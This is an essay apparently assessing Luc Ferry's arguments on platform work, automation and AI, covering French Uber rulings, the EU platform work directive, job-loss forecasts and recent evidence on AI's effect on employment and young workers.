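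Paris has treated Airbnb in much the same way. The city allows hosts to rent out their main home for up to 90 nights a year, down from 120 before 2025.

### Employees or self-employed?

French courts treat a company as an employer if it has the power to give workers orders, check that they carry them out and punish those who do not. On 4 March 2020 the Cour de cassation, the highest court for private disputes, applied this test to a former Uber driver. It held that his self-employment was fictitious and that he had been an employee, even though, as Uber pointed out, he had chosen his own hours. He could not build up his own customers or set his fares, and Uber could reduce the fare if he took an inefficient route and cut off his access if he refused too many rides.

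The ruling allowed the law to constrain Uber more than Ferry had expected, but it did not automatically change the status of other drivers. Each had to bring a case, and a French Senate report describes a growing number of such claims.

Governments meanwhile followed a policy closer to Ferry's. The Conseil d'État (2017), which advises the government on law, had written of "accompanying" uberisation in the title of a study. In April 2021 the state created an authority, Arpe, to organise negotiations between platforms and representatives of their self-employed workers. An Assemblée nationale committee of inquiry, set up after the Uber Files, questioned whether Arpe was adequate, since it covers only some transport and delivery platforms.

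A 2023 agreement under Arpe guaranteed food couriers €11.75 an hour. Yet Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, roughly a third of the minimum wage. This is partly because the guarantee covers only time spent on a delivery. A courier who waits for half of every hour is guaranteed only about €5.90 an hour, before paying for a bicycle, a phone and social contributions.

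A change of status might not help all couriers. In a written question to the government, a deputy in the Assemblée nationale put the share of couriers without a residence permit at 64%, and people who fear deportation rarely take a company to court.

### The European directive

The European Union has gone further than France. Directive 2024/2831 requires member states to presume that someone is an employee when the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work. A platform that disputes this must prove that the person is self-employed. EUROGIP's *Travail de plateforme* (2024) identifies a second aim, to regulate management by algorithm. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems evaluate them, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Many of these rules also protect workers who are truly self-employed, so the directive includes part of what Ferry wanted.

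The European Union (2024) also avoids the two extremes Ferry rejected. In the recitals, it accepts that platform work can make it easier to find a job, earn extra income and organise one's time.

Ferry thought Europe was the right scale for action but doubted that it could act effectively. The directive took nearly three years to negotiate, and the left-wing deputies and senators behind a bill in the Assemblée nationale accuse Macron's governments of trying to stall the directive. But according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026), no government voted against the final text in October 2024, and only Germany abstained.

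Since then, member states have been slow to turn the directive into national law. The deadline was 2 December 2026, and Simet and Bacciarelli counted only three countries, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, that had adopted the necessary laws by the day before. On the deadline, The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported that the Commission was urging member states to act swiftly. The Commission can take late countries to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a directive on whistle-blowers. Until France passes a law, a driver there cannot rely on the directive directly against Uber, because directives bind states, not private companies.

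France is still drafting its law on platform workers. According to Boursorama's *Travailleurs des plateformes* (2026), the labour minister, Jean-Pierre Farandou, said in September that France would miss the deadline and struggle to pass a law before the president's term ends in 2027. According to *Travailleurs des plateformes* on Vie publique, an official French website, a government mission delivered a report on 2 November that proposes new rights for workers and more openness about the algorithms that match them with customers, especially in transport and delivery. But Lebert (2026), in *Statut des travailleur·euses de plateforme*, warns that if the government follows the report, workers will still have to go to the labour courts to obtain their rights, as they have since 2020.

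Elsewhere, authorities have achieved a lot with existing laws. Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems, and Spain is seeking about €450 million from the delivery company Glovo in unpaid contributions and fines. Ferry underestimated this power to enforce existing law. He also expected global markets to overwhelm national politics and saw Europe as a possible remedy. In this case, Europe agreed on a rule and national governments are delaying it. His remark about voters who want reform as long as nothing changes for them explains the French delay better than his theory of globalisation does. Vie publique gives a domestic reason for the missed deadline, which is that parliament was busy with the budget.

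## Automation, AI and the "end of work"

Unlike uberisation, digitisation removes tasks. In the third chapter of *La Révolution transhumaniste*, Ferry also answers the fear that digitisation will end work altogether. He again argues against Rifkin, this time over *The End of Work* (1995).

Rifkin argued in that book that displaced workers had previously been able to find jobs in another sector. Factories were hiring when tractors replaced farm workers, and offices were hiring when automation later replaced factory workers. He thought computers were now cutting jobs on farms, in factories and in offices at once, and that the new knowledge industries would employ only a small elite. He proposed a shorter working week and a "social wage" for people working in charities and associations. The French edition came out in 1996 with a preface by former prime minister Michel Rocard, two years before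 France passed its first law on the 35-hour week.

The forecast has been wrong so far. American employers had about 117 million people on their payrolls in 1995, 142 million in 2015, when Ferry was writing, and 159 million in 2025. The French economist Gilles Saint-Paul points out that predictions of the end of work have always failed, and that work has shrunk only because people work shorter hours. A French worker now works about 1,500 hours a year, roughly half as many as in the mid-nineteenth century.

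### Tasks and jobs

Ferry's main answer to Rifkin is that a machine usually takes over some of the tasks in a job and leaves the rest to a person. He says the consulting firm McKinsey found in November 2015 that machines could do 45% of tasks but only 10% of jobs. The first figure is right. In *Four Fundamentals of Workplace Automation*, Michael Chui, James Manyika and Mehdi Miremadi estimated that technology already demonstrated could do 45% of the activities Americans were paid for. But they estimated that machines could entirely take over less than 5% of occupations, so Ferry's figure is at least double theirs, and the lower one would have supported his argument better. They added that in about 60% of occupations machines could do 30% or more of the work.

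That last figure shows why the distinction protects fewer jobs than Ferry suggests. Suppose ten accountants handle 1,000 client files a year, and software takes over 45% of their tasks. The remaining work is enough for five and a half accountants. Software couldn't do all of any accountant's job, but the firm would need about 800 more files a year to keep all ten.

Whether automation reduces employment in an occupation depends on how many new customers a lower price attracts. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers an American bank branch needed by about a third, according to the economist James Bessen. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers did not fall until decades later, after customers had moved to online banking.

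### Three million jobs

Ferry contrasts McKinsey with the consultancy Roland Berger, which in October 2014 rated 42% of French jobs as highly automatable and expected digitisation to destroy 3 million jobs by 2025. Roland Berger had adapted a method from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, who asked specialists which of 70 occupations computers could take over and extrapolated the answers to 702. The method assumes that everyone in an occupation does the same work. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked instead at the tasks that individual workers reported, and found only 9% of French jobs highly automatable. Ferry's distinction between tasks and jobs therefore makes a large difference to estimates of how many whole jobs could disappear.

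The figure of 3 million jobs also alarmed people more than it should have. A press article on the Centre Pompidou's website put it at a fifth of French jobs, when it was closer to a ninth, and doubted that creative destruction would make up for the losses this time. Ferry objects that the figure is gross, so it leaves out any jobs created in the same period.

Ferry writes that France loses 10,000 jobs a day and creates 9,000. The economists Pierre Cahuc and André Zylberberg had made the first figure famous in 2004, but they counted working days and estimated that France also created about 10,000 jobs a day. At that rate, France loses 3 million jobs every 300 working days. Roland Berger's forecast, spread over eleven years, would have added roughly a tenth to this ordinary turnover. Most of the turnover has little to do with machines, since it comes from some firms shrinking while others in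 the same industry grow.

Ferry's gap of 1,000 jobs a day is less convincing. It implies a net loss of 365,000 jobs a year, or 250,000 if only working days count. France lost jobs on that scale in 2009, during the financial crisis, but in 2015 the national statistics office, INSEE, recorded a gain of more than 100,000. The gap is also the difference between two large rounded numbers, so an error of 10% in either could close it.

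Employment rose for most of the following decade. French unemployment was about 10% when Multitudes' *Réinventer le travail sans emploi* (2017) reported forecasts that digital technology might eventually cut the need for labour by 40 to 50%. Verdugo (2025) notes in *L'IA et l'emploi* that by 2023 unemployment had fallen to its lowest level since 1982, and he expects falling birth rates to leave employers short of workers. The rate had risen to just under 8% by the end of 2025, but France still had about 27 million employees that year, some 2.5 million more than in late 2014. Subsidies account for part of the increase, since the number of apprentices more than doubled after 2018.

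These figures show that new jobs more than replaced the lost ones, as Ferry expected and Rifkin did not, but they don't measure how many jobs software destroyed.

### Cohen and Bouzou on growth

The French economist Daniel Cohen argued in *Le monde est clos et le désir infini* (2015) that new jobs may still be worse than the old ones, and Ferry treats this as a serious objection to Schumpeter. When farm workers moved to factories, productivity rose on the farms they left and was rising fast in the factories they joined. A service worker displaced by software may instead move into a job where productivity hardly rises.

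Suppose a labourer who produces €10,000 a year leaves for a factory job where he produces €20,000, and output per factory worker grows by 4% a year. Twenty years later he produces about €44,000. Now suppose software replaces an office worker who produced €40,000 a year, and she becomes a home carer who produces €25,000. A carer can wash and feed only so many people in a day, so twenty years later she still produces about €25,000. She has a job, but it adds little to economic growth.

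The effect on a whole country depends on the size of each sector. If productivity grows at a rate a in a share s of the economy and at a rate b in the rest, overall growth is roughly

g = s × a + (1 − s) × b

If 40% of the economy grows by 5% and the rest doesn't grow, the whole economy grows by 2%. If the fast-growing sector's share of the economy then falls to 10% because it needs so few people, total growth falls to 0.5%, even though the sector itself still grows by 5%.

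Nicolas Bouzou, whom Ferry sets against Cohen, expects current technology to bring strong growth after its early, destructive years. Céline Antonin, one of Aghion's co-authors, gave this view some support at a French Treasury seminar, recorded in DG Trésor's *Intelligence artificielle et emploi* (2024). She cited an estimate that a new technology raises national productivity only once half of all firms use it.

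Recent French history fits Cohen better. Output per worker was lower in 2023 than in 2019, even though employment had grown. This also counts against the "end of work", because output per worker should have risen sharply if machines had been replacing people on a large scale.

AI could change this, since it raises productivity in services, where Cohen expected stagnation. Antonin reported that an AI assistant immediately made customer-support staff 14% more productive. Forecasts for whole economies vary widely. She cited one forecast that AI would add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth and others that it would add 1.5. After ten years, the economy would be 1% more productive in the first case and 16% in the second. Cherbonnier (2025), in *AI*, thinks the technology seems to be proving the optimists right. But the displaced workers Cohen described found jobs in services because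 machines were bad at that work. If AI makes those services more productive, it helps growth but may also stop them from absorbing displaced workers.

Ferry says that unemployment is neither structural nor irreversible, but declines to choose between Cohen and Bouzou. The two positions are compatible if French unemployment comes mainly from French policy. In 2015, Germany had more than twice as many industrial robots per factory worker as France and less than half the unemployment rate. That comparison supports Ferry on the unemployment of 2016, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a technology that does office work.

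### Protecting people rather than jobs

Ferry wants the state to protect people rather than jobs, above all through training. His example is a bookseller whom Amazon has put out of business. Banning Amazon would deprive readers of a service they want, so Ferry would help the bookseller learn another trade.

This recommendation follows from Ferry's view of who bears the losses, but it is hard to carry out. *What Works?* (2018), by David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber, compared more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes and found that training has little effect in the first year and helps people find work mainly after two or three years. A bookseller who retrains therefore needs an income in the meantime. France gives most workers a personal training account worth €500 a year, up to a limit of €5,000, which will pay for a short course but not for two years of retraining. At the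 Treasury seminar, the law professor Grégoire Loiseau argued that employers should train staff for other jobs before their current tasks disappear, and that employers make too little use of the planning procedures the law provides.

France has also protected booksellers' jobs. A 1981 law lets publishers set the price of a new book and limits discounts to 5%, so Amazon cannot undercut shops by much. Since 2023, online sellers have also had to charge at least €3 for delivering small orders. More than 3,000 independent bookshops remain. *IA et travail* (Gaie and Langlois-Berthelot, 2026), a paper for a French business school's think tank, therefore exaggerates in France's case when it lists bookshops with video rental shops and Kodak among the businesses that digital companies replaced.

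Ferry's principle therefore needs an exception for shops whose customers still want what they sell and will pay slightly more for it, because a price rule can save those shops. His advice still holds for the owner of the video shop, which no price rule could have saved because customers no longer wanted to rent cassettes.

### Ferry after ChatGPT

Ferry returned to the subject after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the book *IA : grand remplacement ou complémentarité ?* (2025). The title plays on "great replacement", a far-right slogan about immigration. According to the publisher's summary, AI systems already write and make images better than the most talented people, and most researchers expect a machine that surpasses us in every field within a decade. The book's seven questions include whether companies without employees will exist, and how to calm people's fears by arranging for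 AI and humans to complement each other.

Two things are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. For example, an accountant whose software prepares the figures may be able to spend more time advising clients and charge more for it. The word "organising" suggests that this will not happen by itself, which is consistent with Ferry's earlier faith in training.

The summary opens with the computer Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess shows that people and computers may not complement each other for long. For some years after that match, a person and a computer playing together could beat either one alone. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters who also had machines. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds almost nothing. Professional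 players still earn a living, but only because spectators like to watch people play.

In his Le Figaro column of 13 May 2026, *Four Scenarios for a Post-Work World*, Ferry considers a much more radical future. He starts from a forecast by Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates that AI assistants and robots will eliminate 90% of jobs, and describes four ways the world might then change. Ten years earlier he had quoted a figure of 10%. Ferry can explore the forecast without accepting it, so the column is compatible with continued trust in Schumpeter. But he now thinks a world without work deserves serious thought, whereas in 2016 he mainly tried to refute the idea.

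Training would not help in such a world, because nine out of ten people would have no job to train for and would need another source of income. Saint-Paul describes five scenarios in which robots can do every human task, and in three of them a class of people hardly works at all. Rochefort (2026), in *Des emplois “réservés aux humains”*, reports that Gates wants to reserve some occupations for people and has revived his idea of a tax on robots. Ferry's principle rules out reserving occupations, because that protects jobs, but the tax could pay for protecting people. France would need something like it, since contributions on wages fund about half of its social spending.

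### AI and jobs so far

Ferry's argument in 2016 assumed that machines take over repetitive tasks. CEPR (2023), a network of economists, says robots replace people who do such tasks, like filling bottles or moving boxes around a warehouse, but that AI extends to almost any job that requires human intelligence. AI agents now write, test and deploy software on their own, and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

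Total employment has not yet fallen as a result. Clubic's *Pourquoi l'intelligence artificielle n'a pas (encore) détruit l'emploi en France* (2026) covers a French Treasury note that found 62% of French people see AI as a threat. The article concludes that economists' findings are less alarming than the public debate. In a 2025 study in Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 workers with official pay records and found that chatbots had changed earnings and hours by no more than about 1%. Their data end in 2024, before companies had AI agents that could complete long tasks.

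Young people are the exception. At the Treasury seminar in 2024, Angelica Salvi Del Pero of the OECD said that employers were adapting to AI by not replacing people who left and by hiring fewer new ones. This protects existing staff but makes it harder for beginners to find work, a pattern that later appeared in American payroll data. Polytechnique Insights' *AI and the workplace* reports that between late 2022 and July 2025, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 6% in the occupations most exposed to AI, by almost 11% in entry-level customer support and by 20% among young software developers.

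AI may not be the only cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic began to cut back before ChatGPT was released. But Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, the Stanford economists who analysed the payrolls, found a relative decline in employment for young people even when they compared workers within the same firm. Older people in the same occupations kept their jobs. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does the work itself, and young people fared better where it mostly helps a person do it. The answer to Ferry's question of whether AI replaces workers or complements them may therefore differ by occupation.

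Gaie and Langlois-Berthelot cite a newer estimate, by the credit insurer Coface and a French jobs observatory, that AI threatens nearly 5 million jobs in France by 2030. Ferry's objection to Roland Berger applies to it too, since "threatened" does not mean destroyed and the figure leaves out new jobs. But if all 5 million jobs went in four years, France's normal job losses would rise by about half, compared with a tenth under the earlier forecast. Aghion, who is generally optimistic about innovation, told France 24, in *Europe's fight to stay in the AI race*, that AI may destroy jobs before it creates them.

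The trouble young people face also weakens Ferry's remedy. Junior lawyers and programmers learn by producing first drafts that senior colleagues correct, and Gaie and Langlois-Berthelot warn that firms which give this work to AI may eventually run out of experts. More courses will not solve the problem if nobody hires the people who take them. Apprenticeship comes closer to a solution, because the government pays firms to employ beginners while they learn. In 2025 the French government cut its bonus for large companies that take on an apprentice from €6,000 to €2,000.
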